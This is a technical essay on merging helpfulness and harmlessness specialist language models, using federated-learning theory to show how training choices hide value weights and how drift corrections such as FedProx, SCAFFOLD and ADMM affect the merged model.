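On Gemma 7B, repeating the cycle improved the trade-off between reward and KL divergence from the original model. Each round requires several reinforcement learning runs. In federated learning terms, the third kind of averaging is an outer step size below 1.

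Applying the same cycle to value specialists would give each copy a different reward, and the moving KL anchor could then let the specialists drift apart. A fixed reference keeps pulling every specialist back towards the same behaviour. An anchor that follows each specialist constrains it less over time, so with enough local steps the specialist can approach the behaviour that maximises its own reward alone. This would bring back the problem of a weak penalty, which hides possible compromises. Resetting the anchors to the merged model each round would limit the drift only if the rounds were short.

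## Whose values the merged model favours

A developer can give helpfulness and harmlessness equal weight in a merge and still get a model that leans towards one of them, because the balance also depends on how long each specialist trained, how large its training steps were and how many specialists represent each value. Developers rarely treat these choices as decisions about values. Even a developer who controls all of them still has to choose a rule for weighing the values, or the groups of people who hold them.

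### Weights that nobody chose

Tao and colleagues apply to merging a theorem that Wang and co-authors proved for federated learning in 2020. Under plain gradient descent, a specialist's task vector adds up all its steps, and each step is a gradient multiplied by the learning rate at that moment. Let $S_i$ be the sum of specialist $i$'s learning rates over its whole training. Its task vector is then $-S_i$ times an average of its gradients. If the developer chose the coefficients $p_i$, the merge follows the gradients with the weights

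$$w_i=\frac{p_i S_i}{\sum_j p_j S_j}.$$

Suppose a helpfulness specialist trains for 2,000 steps and a harmlessness specialist for 500, at the same constant learning rate, and both coefficients are 0.5. The actual weights are then 0.8 and 0.2. The weights would be the same if both specialists took 500 steps but the helpfulness specialist had four times the learning rate. The schedule matters too, because a learning rate that falls linearly to zero adds up to half as much as one that stays at its starting value for the same number of steps.

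Repeated merging then moves toward the optimum of $\sum_i w_iL_i$ instead of the intended $\sum_i p_iL_i$, where $L_i$ is the loss for value $i$. Federated learning researchers call this objective inconsistency. In the two-weight network from the earlier sections, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 move the joint optimum from (0.80, −0.80) to (0.95, −0.38). The helpfulness loss falls from 1.8 to 1.0, while the harmlessness loss doubles from 1.8 to 3.6. The new model is still Pareto-optimal, so a developer who checked only for Pareto optimality would miss the shift.

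The theorem also bounds the damage. At the intended optimum, the gradient of the joint loss $L$ is zero. After a merge with hidden weights, its expected square is at most

$$2\big[\chi^2(\alpha^2-1)+1\big]\varepsilon+2\chi^2\zeta^2,\qquad \chi^2=\sum_i\frac{(p_i-w_i)^2}{w_i}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the corresponding bound for the reweighted loss, and $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ describe how much the separate objectives disagree. $\zeta^2$ limits how large the separate gradients can be at a point where their weighted sum is zero. Better optimisation can reduce $\varepsilon$ but not $2\chi^2\zeta^2$. This remaining error is the product of the mismatch in weights, 0.56 in the example, and the disagreement between objectives. If a single model is best for every value at once, $\zeta$ can be zero and the hidden weights cause no lasting error. One model can come close to this for reading digits and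 recognising cars, but not for helpfulness and harmlessness on borderline requests.

When the objectives disagree, a single merge can't reduce even $\varepsilon$ to zero, because training the specialists longer shrinks one part of it but increases another.

The ratio of 0.8 to 0.2 assumes that both specialists are still a long way from their optima. A specialist that has nearly converged hardly moves, however many more steps it takes. The earlier quadratic formula for how far a specialist travels gives the actual weights. For two values with the same curvature and equal coefficients, they are:

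| Learning rate × curvature | Distance covered in 2,000 steps | Distance covered in 500 steps | Actual weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 18% | 5% | 0.79 and 0.21 |
| 0.001 | 86% | 39% | 0.69 and 0.31 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 99% | 0.50 and 0.50 |

Training both specialists fully therefore removes this distortion, but the KL penalty can introduce another. A fully trained specialist's probabilities depend on its reward divided by its penalty strength $\kappa_i$. Averaging the specialists' parameters approximates taking the product of their distributions, which weights each reward in proportion to $p_i/\kappa_i$, where $p_i$ is the merging coefficient. If the helpfulness specialist trained with $\kappa=0.05$ and the harmlessness specialist with $\kappa=0.2$, equal coefficients again give the rewards weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Multiplying the helpfulness reward model's scores by four would have the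 same effect if the penalties were equal.

Ordinary tuning creates such differences, because each specialist has its own best learning rate and stopping point. Tao and colleagues fine-tuned the image model CLIP on eight tasks, tried learning rates that differed by a factor of 100 and various numbers of steps, and kept the best checkpoint for each task. The merge of all eight had, on average, 67.3% of the specialists' accuracy, compared with 77.3% when all the specialists had trained with the same learning rate and number of steps. On traffic signs, the figures were 41.0% and 69.5%. Across all 247 combinations of two or more tasks, matched training gave the more accurate merge in 92% of cases.

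Hidden weights probably explain only a small part of this gap, because normalised averaging, which cancels them, recovered about two of the ten points. A high learning rate also pushes a specialist further from the shared starting point, where averaging works less well.

### Agreement over a network

Hidden weights also appear when there is no central server to do the merging. Chen and Sayed (2012), in *Distributed Pareto Optimization via Diffusion Strategies*, study a network of agents, each with its own cost to minimise, that can exchange weights only with their neighbours. No single model minimises every cost, so the goal is for all the agents to reach the same Pareto-optimal model. In one version of the method, every agent repeats two steps:

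1. Adapt: agent $k$ takes one gradient step of size $\mu_k$ on its own cost.
2. Combine: it replaces its weights with a weighted average of its own new weights and its neighbours'.

The combination matrix records how much weight each agent gives to every other agent. The method resembles federated averaging with a single local step, except that an agent's influence takes several rounds to spread across the network.

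Chen and Sayed (2013), in *On the Learning Behavior of Adaptive Networks*, work out which compromise the agents reach. With small step sizes, they end up close to the point where

$$\sum_k \mu_k\theta_k\,\nabla J_k(w)=0,$$

with $J_k$ as agent $k$'s cost and $\theta_k$ as its influence in the network. To find an agent's influence, take every agent that includes it in an average, multiply that agent's influence by the weight it gives, and add up the results. (In matrix terms, $\theta$ is the eigenvector of the combination matrix with eigenvalue one.) The solution is Pareto-optimal, and the costs count in proportion to step size times influence. This is the same structure as $p_iS_i$ in a merge, with network position in place of the merging coefficient.

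A small network shows how much an agent's position can matter. One agent, the hub, exchanges weights with four others, which exchange weights only with it. All five agents use the same step size. The table compares three common rules for combining weights. Each agent counts as one of its own connections.

| Rule | Weight given to a neighbour | Hub's weight in the compromise | Weight of each other agent |
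|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | The same for every connection | 38% | 15% |
| Relative degree | Proportional to the neighbour's connections | 54% | 12% |
| Metropolis | One divided by the larger of the two agents' numbers of connections | 20% | 20% |

Under the averaging rule, every agent gives its neighbours equal weight, yet the hub's objective counts two and a half times as much as any other agent's. The Metropolis rule avoids this because any two neighbours give each other the same weight.

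*On the Asymptotic Bias of the Diffusion-Based Distributed Pareto Optimization* (Arablouei, Doğançay and colleagues, 2015) calculates the resulting error when the intended compromise weights everyone equally. In simulations with 50 agents and about four neighbours each, smaller step sizes removed the error only if the agents used the Metropolis rule and all had the same step size. Otherwise the error levelled off at a fixed value, which the paper's formula predicted accurately. A designer who can't equalise the step sizes can compensate by making each agent's influence inversely proportional to its step size $\mu_k$. Chen and Sayed show that in any strongly connected network, the designer can produce any desired set of influences by choosing a suitable combination matrix.

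Even with the correct averaging weights, constant step sizes leave a small bias because each agent keeps moving towards its own optimum. For example, two agents have costs with the same curvature of 1 and optima at 1 and −1. Each averages its parameters with the other's, weighting its own by three-quarters and the other's by one quarter. With a step size of 0.1, they settle at about 0.09 and −0.09 instead of the joint optimum of 0. Halving the step size roughly halves the distance. Chen and Sayed prove that, in general, the bias is proportional to the step size when steps are small, provided that the agents' influences and step sizes match. Noise in the gradients usually adds a larger error. Chen and Sayed accept both errors because an agent whose steps shrink to zero can no longer respond when its cost changes. Their proofs assume a strongly convex total cost, so they are at best a guide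 for language models.

Their example of a network decision is an investment in five assets. Of ten agents, three observe returns, four observe risk, two know tax rules and one knows the budget. The network was nearly as accurate as a central optimiser when the steps were small. At a step size of 0.1, an older consensus method had about six times the squared error of the adapt-then-combine version. The agents counted equally, so the total cost included risk four times and returns three times. The investment policy in this simulation therefore depended partly on how many agents observed each quantity.

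The number of clients holding each value affects language models in the same way. Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, divided Bai and colleagues' data among ten clients, giving each only helpfulness or only harmlessness comparisons. They tested an existing method, FedBiscuit, in which clients jointly train a small network to pick the better of two replies, and a language model then learns from its choices. GPT-4o compared the trained model's replies with those of a frozen baseline. With two helpfulness clients and eight harmlessness clients, the trained model won 44% of comparisons on helpfulness and 78% on harmlessness. With the proportions reversed, it won 51% on helpfulness and 70% on harmlessness.

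A developer can make the same mistake with specialists. If they train one for helpfulness and three for avoiding different harms, such as self-harm, weapons and privacy violations, averaging the four equally gives three-quarters of the nominal weight to avoiding harm.

### Choosing a rule on purpose

The usual deliberate rule is the mean, possibly with weights, which is what the joint objective maximises. Its weakness is that a large gain for one group can pay for a loss to another. The worst-group rule maximises the lowest reward instead. Park and colleagues proposed a formula in 2024 that covers both. For $N$ groups with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_N$, it is

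$$\mathrm{Agg}_a(r)=\frac1a\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e^{a r_i}\Big).$$

This approaches the mean as $a$ goes to zero, the minimum as $a$ goes to minus infinity, and the maximum as $a$ goes to plus infinity. For two groups with rewards of 0.9 and 0.3, the mean is 0.6, the minimum is 0.3, and $a=-5$ gives 0.43.

Taking the minimum of several rewards makes sense only if they share a scale, and rewards from models trained on comparisons don't. Adding 10 to every harmlessness score doesn't change the reward model's predictions, because they depend only on differences between scores. It also doesn't change which model is best under the mean rule. But under the worst-group rule, harmlessness could go from being the lowest score, which determines the choice of model, to having no effect on that choice.

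The ranking also depends on whether the rule takes the minimum of the average scores or the minimum for each reply. In the painkiller example, three models tied under the mean rule. One always approved the dose (0.9 for helpfulness, 0.2 for harmlessness), one always sent people to a doctor (0.1 and 1.0) and one switched between the two (0.5 and 0.6). Taking the minimum of the averages ranks the inconsistent model first, because its lower score is 0.5. Taking the minimum for each reply and then averaging gives 0.2, 0.1 and 0.15, so the inconsistent model no longer ranks first. A developer who wants both fairness between values and consistent answers therefore has a reason to apply the rule to individual replies.

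Multiple-gradient descent looks for an update that improves every value at once, so the weights don't have to be set in advance. Let $g_i$ be the direction that improves value $i$ fastest. The method chooses nonnegative weights $\lambda_i$ that sum to one and make the combined direction $d=\sum_i\lambda_ig_i$ as short as possible. Then $g_i\cdot d\ge\|d\|^2$ for every $i$, so a small enough step along $d$ improves every value unless $d$ is zero. If $d$ is zero, no direction improves every value to first order, and the method stops.

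In the two-weight network, the equal average of the specialists is at (0, 0), where both losses are 5. The directions of fastest improvement there are (9, 1) for helpfulness and (−1, −9) for harmlessness, and their shortest combination is (4, −4). Following it leads straight to the jointly trained model at (0.8, −0.8), where both losses are 1.8. But if the method starts from the helpfulness specialist at (1, 1), it stops immediately, because any move would make helpfulness worse, and the harmlessness loss stays at 20. The method preserves whatever the starting model already does well, so the choice of starting model determines which values the result favours, as the averaging weights otherwise would. The method also needs gradients computed at the current model, which a finished task vector doesn't supply.

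### Federated preference studies

Several recent studies test such rules on groups of people with different opinions. They combine rewards or preferences while training a single model, so they test the choice of objective but not whether averaging finished specialists can achieve it.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) treated countries as groups and used 2,554 multiple-choice questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys, such as whether Germany has too much influence in the European Union. A two-billion-parameter version of Gemma had to predict how a "typical group" would divide its answers or rank the options. The prompt didn't name a country, so the model had to give one answer for all of them. For each country, a small separate network predicted the real distribution of answers, and the country's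 reward measured how close the model came. A server combined the rewards and trained the model with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO.

The researchers compared the mean, minimum and maximum with an adaptive rule that gives more weight to groups that scored poorly in earlier rounds. The adaptive rule switches off when a fairness index reaches 0.9. For each question, the index is $1/(1+v^2)$, where $v$ is the standard deviation of the groups' rewards divided by their mean, so the index is 1 when the rewards are identical.

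The paper recommends the adaptive rule, but the adaptive and mean rules performed similarly. On two measures of predicted answers, Wasserstein distance and cosine similarity, the index was already 0.98 and 0.97 after ordinary supervised training. With rewards based on either measure, the adaptive rule would have acted as a plain average from the start, and the two rules tied on average and worst-group distance. In the ranking task, when the researchers trained on the Borda score, which gives more credit for placing the top options correctly, the adaptive rule had the higher average (0.61 against 0.58), but the mean rule did better for the worst-off country (0.47 against 0.45).

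The clearest sign that these groups don't conflict much comes from the maximum rule, which trains only on the reward of the best-served country and so should serve the others poorly. When the training reward was Kendall's tau, another measure of agreement between rankings, the worst-off country instead had a Borda score of 0.44, higher than under any other rule. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that the survey data may favour agreement between groups.

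*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) develops the adaptive rule further. It keeps a running score $h_g$ for each group, combining 80% of the old score with 20% of the latest average reward, and sets the group's weight in proportion to $e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}$. If two groups have scores of 0.8 and 0.6, the worse-off group gets 88% of the weight, but if the scores are 0.62 and 0.60, it gets only 55%. No group's weight falls to zero. The method switches to a plain average only when the fairness index reaches 0.99, so the adaptive rule should stay active longer than in the earlier study.

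The new experiments covered three small models and two sets of groups: countries in the Pew surveys and American demographic groups in the OpinionQA dataset. APPA improved the worst-off group's score by up to 28% over averaging. The table gives the worst-off group's Borda score in the ranking task.

| Groups and model | Before any fine-tuning | Mean | Minimum | APPA | APPA's gain over the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
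| Countries, Gemma-2-2B | 0.434 | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 | 28% |
| Countries, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.351 | 0.417 | 0.431 | 0.487 | 17% |
| Countries, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.277 | 0.353 | 0.409 | 0.429 | 22% |
| US groups, Gemma-2-2B | 0.255 | 0.309 | 0.312 | 0.315 | 2% |
| US groups, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.231 | 0.270 | 0.294 | 0.285 | 6% |
| US groups, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.218 | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.230 | 10% |

The largest gain is partly due to a poor baseline. Training Gemma on the mean left its worst-off country with a lower score than before fine-tuning, and APPA raised that original score by only 6%. Gains were also smaller when the models predicted the distribution of answers, at about 4% on the country data and 2% on the American data for the two larger models.

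There is another reason to be careful about crediting fairness for the result. The mean rule trains directly on the average reward, so with enough training no other rule should beat it on the average, but APPA did in five of the six ranking comparisons. For Gemma on the country data, APPA's average was 0.511 and the mean rule's was 0.469. This suggests that APPA's rewards made training easier or that the runs varied by chance, and the tables give no spread over repeated runs. Similarly, the minimum rule is meant to protect the worst-off group, but it beat APPA for that group in only two cases. This may be partly because the rule takes a separate minimum for each question, and the worst-off group can change between questions, while the score in the table averages each group over all the questions before taking the minimum.

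Still, the results give developers a reason to report the worst-off group's score as well as the average. A developer who merges specialists can also use any of these rules to choose the coefficients, by scoring candidate merges on held-out prompts. But the developer can choose only among the models that averaging produces. In the two-weight network, a developer using the worst-value rule could do no better than the equal average.

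### One model or several

If groups want incompatible things, no shared model can satisfy them all, and a better aggregation rule only changes which groups are disappointed. Koo and colleagues argue for personalising the model instead. Their method, FedVPA-GP, describes each client's preferences with a short list of numbers, inferred from the replies the client chose and rejected. The clients train a network that predicts choices from these numbers, and a server averages the network's shared parts. The server then trains one language model that takes the numbers as an extra input, so that it can behave differently for different clients.

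Getting the model to use the numbers is difficult when each client has little data. In a simpler version, the numbers for helpfulness clients and harmlessness clients stayed mixed together, so they carried little information about the kind of client. The researchers added a training term that pulls the numbers for the two kinds of client towards separate points. They also let each client use statistical information from others with similar preferences.

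With ten clients, half of each kind, a single shared Gemma-2B model trained with a federated version of DPO won 52% of comparisons on helpfulness and 83% on harmlessness. The personalised model won 73% and 96%. With 100 clients, each holding less data, the shared model fell to 41% on helpfulness and the personalised one to 60%. In another test, the personalised method inferred preferences for clients who had not taken part in training. Its win rates for them were only two to three percentage points lower than for clients who had.

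Personalisation also adds little overhead in this design. On the smaller Qwen model, the additional parts contained about 0.9 million weights, or 0.18% of the base model, and each training round took 18% longer than with federated DPO. Keeping several finished specialists takes more storage, though low-rank adapters reduce the amount, and each user's request needs only one specialist.

The win rates don't show that personalisation resolves the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. A model that can switch modes has an advantage over a shared model if each mode only has to serve the clients who want it. The important measure for safety is how harmless the model remains in its helpful mode, which separate win rates for the two values don't establish.

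There is also an objection in principle. Letting people choose short answers or a formal tone does little harm to anyone else, but harmlessness often protects people outside the conversation. Someone who wants help tracking a former partner may be satisfied with a helpful mode, but the former partner is not one of the clients, so the average includes no reward for them. A system that infers preferences from past choices could also let a malicious user get a more permissive model by consistently choosing permissive replies. Koo and colleagues themselves warn that extreme personalisation could reinforce harmful biases, and call for safety guardrails alongside it.

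One answer is for the developer to set a minimum level of harmlessness that every version of the model must meet and let users' preferences decide the rest. This abandons the weighted sum for harmlessness, since no amount of extra helpfulness can make up for falling below the minimum.

Merging can make meeting such a floor reduce helpfulness more than necessary. Suppose the harmlessness loss in the two-weight network must not exceed 3.6. The best model that meets this limit has a helpfulness loss of 1.0, but the best average of the two specialists has a helpfulness loss of 6.6. A developer who sees only the averages might greatly overestimate how much helpfulness must be given up for safety, and lower the floor.

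People may also disagree about which values belong in the floor, and averaging their preferences can't settle that until someone decides whose preferences count. Even an agreed floor has to apply to each reply, because a minimum for average harmlessness would still allow some dangerous replies.

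## Correcting drift while the specialists train

Client drift makes repeated merging settle at a point away from the joint optimum. Merging more often reduces this bias, but it gives up the long stretches of separate training that made averaging attractive. Federated learning researchers have therefore tried to change the separate training itself. Their corrections keep each client near the merged model, add information about the other clients' gradients, penalize disagreement between clients, or share some data among them. Each correction has a counterpart in alignment, though often a loose one.

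### Holding specialists near the merged model

FedProx, a federated algorithm from 2018, adds a penalty for moving away from the latest merged model $w$. Each local step becomes

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\big(\nabla L_i(\theta)+\beta(\theta-w)\big),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the pull. Mitra and colleagues work out where this leads when losses are quadratic. For a single weight with curvature $h_i$, a specialist that takes $K$ local steps covers the fraction

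$$a_i=\frac{h_i}{h_i+\beta}\Big[1-\big(1-\eta(h_i+\beta)\big)^K\Big]$$

of the way to its own optimum. The merged model then settles at the average of the specialists' optima, weighted by $p_ia_i$, as it does without the penalty. What changes is the fraction. Long training brings every $a_i$ to 1 without a penalty, but only to $h_i/(h_i+\beta)$ with one. When $\beta$ is large, that is nearly proportional to curvature, as the joint optimum requires.

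The table applies this to the two-weight network from the earlier sections, with equal importance and unlimited local steps. Joint training reaches (0.80, −0.80), with a loss of 1.80 on each value.

| Penalty β | Resting point | Loss on each value | Rounds to get 1,000 times closer to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 5.00 | 1 |
| 3 | (0.50, −0.50) | 2.25 | 10 |
| 9 | (0.67, −0.67) | 1.89 | 20 |
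| 99 | (0.79, −0.79) | 1.80 | 145 |

The penalty removes most of the bias but never all of it, and training slows as the bias shrinks. A smaller step size can reduce the bias by a similar amount in fewer rounds. With five local steps and $\eta=0.1$, repeated merging without a penalty settles at a loss of 2.5. A penalty of 5 lowers this to 2.01 in 14 rounds, while halving the step size instead lowers it to 1.97 in 8 rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues also found no theoretical advantage for FedProx over federated averaging in the case they compared, where gradients were exact and the clients had very similar optima.

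With few local steps, the penalty can even make the bias worse. Mitra and colleagues give an example with two clients, whose losses are $\tfrac12(\theta-3)^2$ and $(\theta-50)^2$. After two local steps per round, FedProx settles at a distance of

$$\frac{94\,\eta}{3\,[\,6-\eta(5+3\beta)\,]}$$

from the joint optimum. This is never zero for a positive step size, and it grows with $\beta$. At $\eta=0.1$ it is 0.57 without a penalty and 0.78 with $\beta=5$. The reason is that the first local step starts at the merged model, where the clients' steps average out to a step of joint training. In the second step, the penalty undoes part of that good movement and leaves the drift in place.

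### Fixed and moving anchors

The KL penalty in RLHF also discourages a specialist from moving away from a reference model, but it is only a partial counterpart of FedProx. FedProx penalises a change to any weight equally, while the KL penalty ignores changes that don't affect the model's output probabilities. The KL penalty also usually keeps the starting model as a fixed reference, whereas FedProx updates its reference each round.

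Keeping the penalty centred on the starting weights changes where training settles. Suppose the two-weight network starts at (0, 0), the penalty is 9 and the specialists train to completion. If the penalty always pulls towards (0, 0), the helpfulness specialist ends every round at (0.5, 0.1) and the harmlessness specialist at (−0.1, −0.5). Their average is (0.2, −0.2), with a loss of 3.6 on each value, and further rounds change nothing. FedProx uses the same penalty but recentres it on the new average each round, which lowers the loss to 1.89.

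A developer could make the KL penalty behave more like FedProx by resetting the reference to the merged model after each merge. But the original penalty also guards against replies that exploit flaws in the reward model, and a moving reference no longer limits the model's total drift. Also keeping a weak penalty toward the original reference would restore some of that protection.

In *Vision Paper*, Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026) tried such resets in federated DPO. Five clients trained a very small language model, with 16 million weights and no pretraining, on 120 preference pairs. The pairs came from Bai and colleagues' data and from Reddit votes, in proportions that differed between clients. Resetting the reference every four rounds brought the loss to about 0.62 by round 50, while training on the pooled data reached 0.42. Without resets, the loss stayed between 0.68 and 0.70. A model that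 hasn't moved from its reference has a DPO loss of 0.69, so the run without resets had learned almost nothing.

The same experiment included a version with no server, in which clients averaged their weights with their neighbours' weights. Resets made the results worse in this version. Clients that kept their original references reached 0.55, the best of any distributed method, while clients that reset them stalled near 0.69. Resetting also changes the loss that training minimizes, which makes the figures harder to compare. A test of this size shows little more than that the schedule matters.

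WARP's anchor, a moving average of each copy's own weights, sits between the two extremes. Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026), in *EMAgnet*, studied the same kind of anchor in two-player games. After each update they moved the anchor a small fraction $\tau$ of the way towards the current policy:

$$\theta_{\text{anchor}}\leftarrow(1-\tau)\,\theta_{\text{anchor}}+\tau\,\theta .$$

Compared with a penalty that pulls the policy towards choosing every move equally often, the moving anchor produced policies that were harder to exploit in most of the games, especially those with many hopeless moves. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where players had to walk across a grid to choose a move, training with the moving anchor converged within 2 million steps, while one of the two baselines learned nothing for about 7 million.

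The moving anchor did well in these games because it stops pulling the policy towards moves that the policy no longer makes. This is less clearly an advantage for a helpfulness specialist, which may stop producing careful answers that the starting model would have given.

Restarting each anchor at the merged model limits drift only if the rounds are short. At WARP's update rate of 1% per step, the merged model still makes up 67% of the anchor after 40 local steps, so the anchor works much like FedProx's. After 500 steps, the merged model makes up less than 1% of the anchor.

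### Adding the other rewards' gradients

Penalties slow all movement, including movement that would help. Karimireddy and colleagues designed SCAFFOLD to cancel only the drift. Each client stores an estimate $c_i$ of its own gradient, called a control variate, and the server stores the average $c$. A local step is then

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\big(\nabla L_i(\theta)-c_i+c\big).$$

The difference $c-c_i$ estimates how the average gradient differs from the client's own. If the estimates were perfect, every client would take the same steps as in joint training.

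Mitra and colleagues' algorithm, FedLin, uses the gradients at the merged model as its estimates. This is a form of gradient tracking. With $L=\sum_ip_iL_i$ as the joint loss, the local step is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\big(\nabla L_i(\theta)-\nabla L_i(w)+\nabla L(w)\big).$$

If $w$ is the joint optimum and every specialist starts there, the first two terms cancel and the third is zero by definition, so no specialist moves, however many local steps it takes. In the two-weight network, the gradients at the optimum (0.8, −0.8) are (−1.8, −1.8) for the helpfulness loss and (1.8, 1.8) for the harmlessness loss. Without the correction, each specialist would follow its own gradient away from the optimum.

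For quadratic losses there is no other resting point. With a single weight, one round changes the merged model by

$$-\nabla L(w)\sum_i p_i\,\frac{1-(1-\eta h_i)^K}{h_i},$$

and, with step sizes small enough for each specialist's own training to be stable, this is zero only when the joint gradient is zero.

Mitra and colleagues point out a small weakness in SCAFFOLD. Its control variates date from the previous round, so the merged model can reach the joint optimum and still move off it in the next round. The model stays there only when the control variates have converged too.

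#### What the correction costs

With five local steps and $\eta=0.1$, gradient tracking gets 1,000 times closer to the joint optimum of the two-weight network in 6 rounds. Uncorrected merging converges equally fast, but to the wrong point. With ten local steps, however, gradient tracking needs about 70 rounds, and with twenty it diverges, because each specialist's estimate of the other gradients stays fixed during a round. Along $x$, where helpfulness has the steep curvature, the harmlessness specialist keeps following an old slope long after it has passed the optimum.

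Mitra and colleagues avoid this by making the step size inversely proportional to the number of local steps. They prove that the error then shrinks by a constant factor each round for strongly convex losses, however different the clients are. But taking more local steps does not improve the guaranteed factor, and they show that it brings no speedup on some simple quadratic problems.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove a more favourable result for quadratics. Extra local steps save rounds when the clients' losses have similar curvature, even if their optima are far apart. Unfortunately, uncorrected merging is also nearly unbiased when the curvatures are similar, so the correction is least needed in the cases where it saves the most time.

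*Composite Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Data* (Zhang, Hu and Johansson, 2023) presents a method that needs less communication than SCAFFOLD. SCAFFOLD's clients send control variates as well as weights. In the newer method, each client sends one set of numbers per round and works out its correction from the change in the merged model. In a test with 30 clients and a simple classifier, the method reached the exact optimum when gradients were exact, while two uncorrected methods with fixed step sizes stopped short of it.

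#### What still separates it from joint training

Applied to values, gradient tracking has the helpfulness specialist minimise

$$L_{\text{help}}(\theta)+\big(\nabla L(w)-\nabla L_{\text{help}}(w)\big)\cdot\theta .$$

The second term contains the information about harmlessness, as a linear approximation that stays fixed until the next merge. To compute it, each team scores the merged model's replies with its own reward model, and the teams exchange the resulting gradients. SCAFFOLD also has an option that reuses the gradients from the previous round, so the teams need no extra scoring. Neither method requires the teams to share their reward models or preference data.

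This method is the same as joint training if the specialists take one local step per round. When they take more, the other rewards affect each specialist's training once per round instead of at every step. That could be worthwhile if the harmlessness data belonged to a hospital that was not allowed to share it, or if scoring replies were very expensive. A laboratory that can run all its reward models together would gain little.

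The correction also removes much of what made specialists useful. *Rewarded soups* allowed the developer to choose the balance between two values after training by changing the averaging coefficients. With the correction, the developer has to choose the importance weights $p_i$ before training, because they are part of the joint gradient. Each copy is then trained toward the same compromise, so averaging the copies with different coefficients no longer covers the range between the two values.

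Language models raise difficulties that the convex theory leaves out. Gradients from reinforcement learning are noisy, so subtracting one estimate and adding another can introduce more error from noise than it removes by correcting drift. DPO gradients are less noisy but go out of date quickly because, as Jiang and colleagues note, a preference pair contributes less and less once the model has learned to tell the two replies apart.

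#### Every reward on every client

A more radical option is to let every client train on all the rewards. *FIRM* (Nourzad, Roknilamouki and colleagues, 2025) does this for helpfulness and harmlessness. Each client computes a gradient for every reward and combines them using multiple-gradient descent, which searches for a direction that improves all the values. The server then averages the clients' weights as usual. Combining the gradients on each client avoids sending a separate one for each reward to the server, which would multiply the communication by the number of rewards.

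The clients still drift apart even though none of them is a specialist any longer. Nourzad and colleagues call this multi-objective disagreement drift. It happens because the weights $\lambda_j$ chosen by multiple-gradient descent can change sharply when the gradients are similar. For example, if both rewards' gradients point the same way, sampling noise might give one client a helpfulness gradient of length 1.0 and a harmlessness gradient of length 1.1, and give another client the reverse. The method then puts all the weight on the shorter gradient, so the first client trains only on helpfulness and the second only on harmlessness.

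FIRM's correction adds a penalty to the choice of weights:

$$\min_\lambda\;\Big\|\sum_j\lambda_jg_j\Big\|^2+\beta\,\|\lambda\|^2 .$$

With $\beta=1$, the first client's weights become 0.55 and 0.45, and the second client's become 0.45 and 0.55. A very large $\beta$ would give every reward equal weight, which is ordinary joint training. The developer can also favour one reward by using a different penalty for each.

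Nourzad and colleagues prove that a simplified version of their method approaches a point where no small change improves every value. They bound the drift by an expression proportional to $K/(\beta\sqrt B)$, where $B$ is the number of prompts in a batch, so larger batches also help. In their experiments, the unregularised version was unstable and earned lower rewards. This work shows that even when every client has every reward, a source of drift remains that is unrelated to conflicting values. It doesn't show how to repair specialists that were each trained on one reward.

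### Charging for disagreement

Consensus ADMM (the alternating direction method of multipliers) treats agreement between the specialists as a constraint. Each specialist has a price $u_i$ for every weight, which starts at zero and builds up for as long as the specialist disagrees with the others. For equally important values, each round has three steps:

1. Specialist $i$ finds the weights $\theta_i$ that minimise $L_i(\theta)+u_i\cdot(\theta-w)+\tfrac{\rho}{2}\|\theta-w\|^2$.
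2. The server sets $w$ to the average of the new $\theta_i$.
3. Each price $u_i$ changes by $\rho(\theta_i-w)$.

The first round is the same as FedProx with $\beta=\rho$, because the dual variables are still zero. In later rounds, if a specialist's value for some weight keeps ending up above the average, the penalty for being above it grows. The updates can stop only when every specialist's weights equal $w$. At that point each specialist's dual variables cancel its own gradient, and since the dual variables always sum to zero across specialists, the gradients do too, which makes $w$ the joint optimum.

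In the two-weight network with $\rho=3$, the merged $x$ rises from 0 to 0.25, 0.50, 0.67, 0.77 and 0.81 over the first five rounds. FedProx with the same quadratic penalty would stop at 0.50. The linear penalty on each weight settles at 1.8 per unit for the helpfulness specialist and −1.8 per unit for the harmlessness specialist. With those linear penalties in place, each specialist could train to completion on its own and still reach (0.8, −0.8).

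FedDyn, a federated method from 2021, keeps a similar running correction for each client and also works when only some clients take part in a round. Like ADMM, it needs only the weights that clients exchange anyway. The harmlessness team would never see a helpfulness score, and its specialist would rely on the corrections alone to account for how much each change would set back helpfulness.

The first step is the weak point because no specialist trained by reinforcement learning minimises its loss exactly. Zhang and colleagues point out that two related methods, FedDR and FedADMM, must solve their local problems more and more accurately as training goes on, which takes an impractical number of local steps. A third method, FedSplit, tolerates a fixed inaccuracy but only gets within some distance of the optimum, and Mitra and colleagues found cases where it diverged.

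Safe RLHF, an alignment method that Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, adjusts its penalty for harm during training. It trains one reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, then maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on average harm. The Lagrange multiplier, which sets the penalty for each unit of harm, rises while the model exceeds the limit and falls towards zero while the model stays below it.

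Safe RLHF uses the same mathematics as ADMM but a different constraint. It trains one model, so it has no specialists to keep together. Its multiplier effectively sets the importance weights. For instance, if the harmlessness loss in the two-weight network is capped at 3.6, the multiplier settles at about 0.25, which corresponds to weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness. In ADMM, the importance weights are fixed in advance, and the multipliers make the specialists converge on the model those weights imply. In principle, a developer could use both methods, with one multiplier to enforce the harm limit and the others to keep the specialists together.

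### Training each specialist on a mixture

Another remedy from federated learning is to give all clients some common data. If a share $s$ of each client's training comes from a representative common pool, client $i$ minimises $(1-s)L_i+sL$ instead of $L_i$. Training each value specialist on a mixture of all rewards has exactly the same form.

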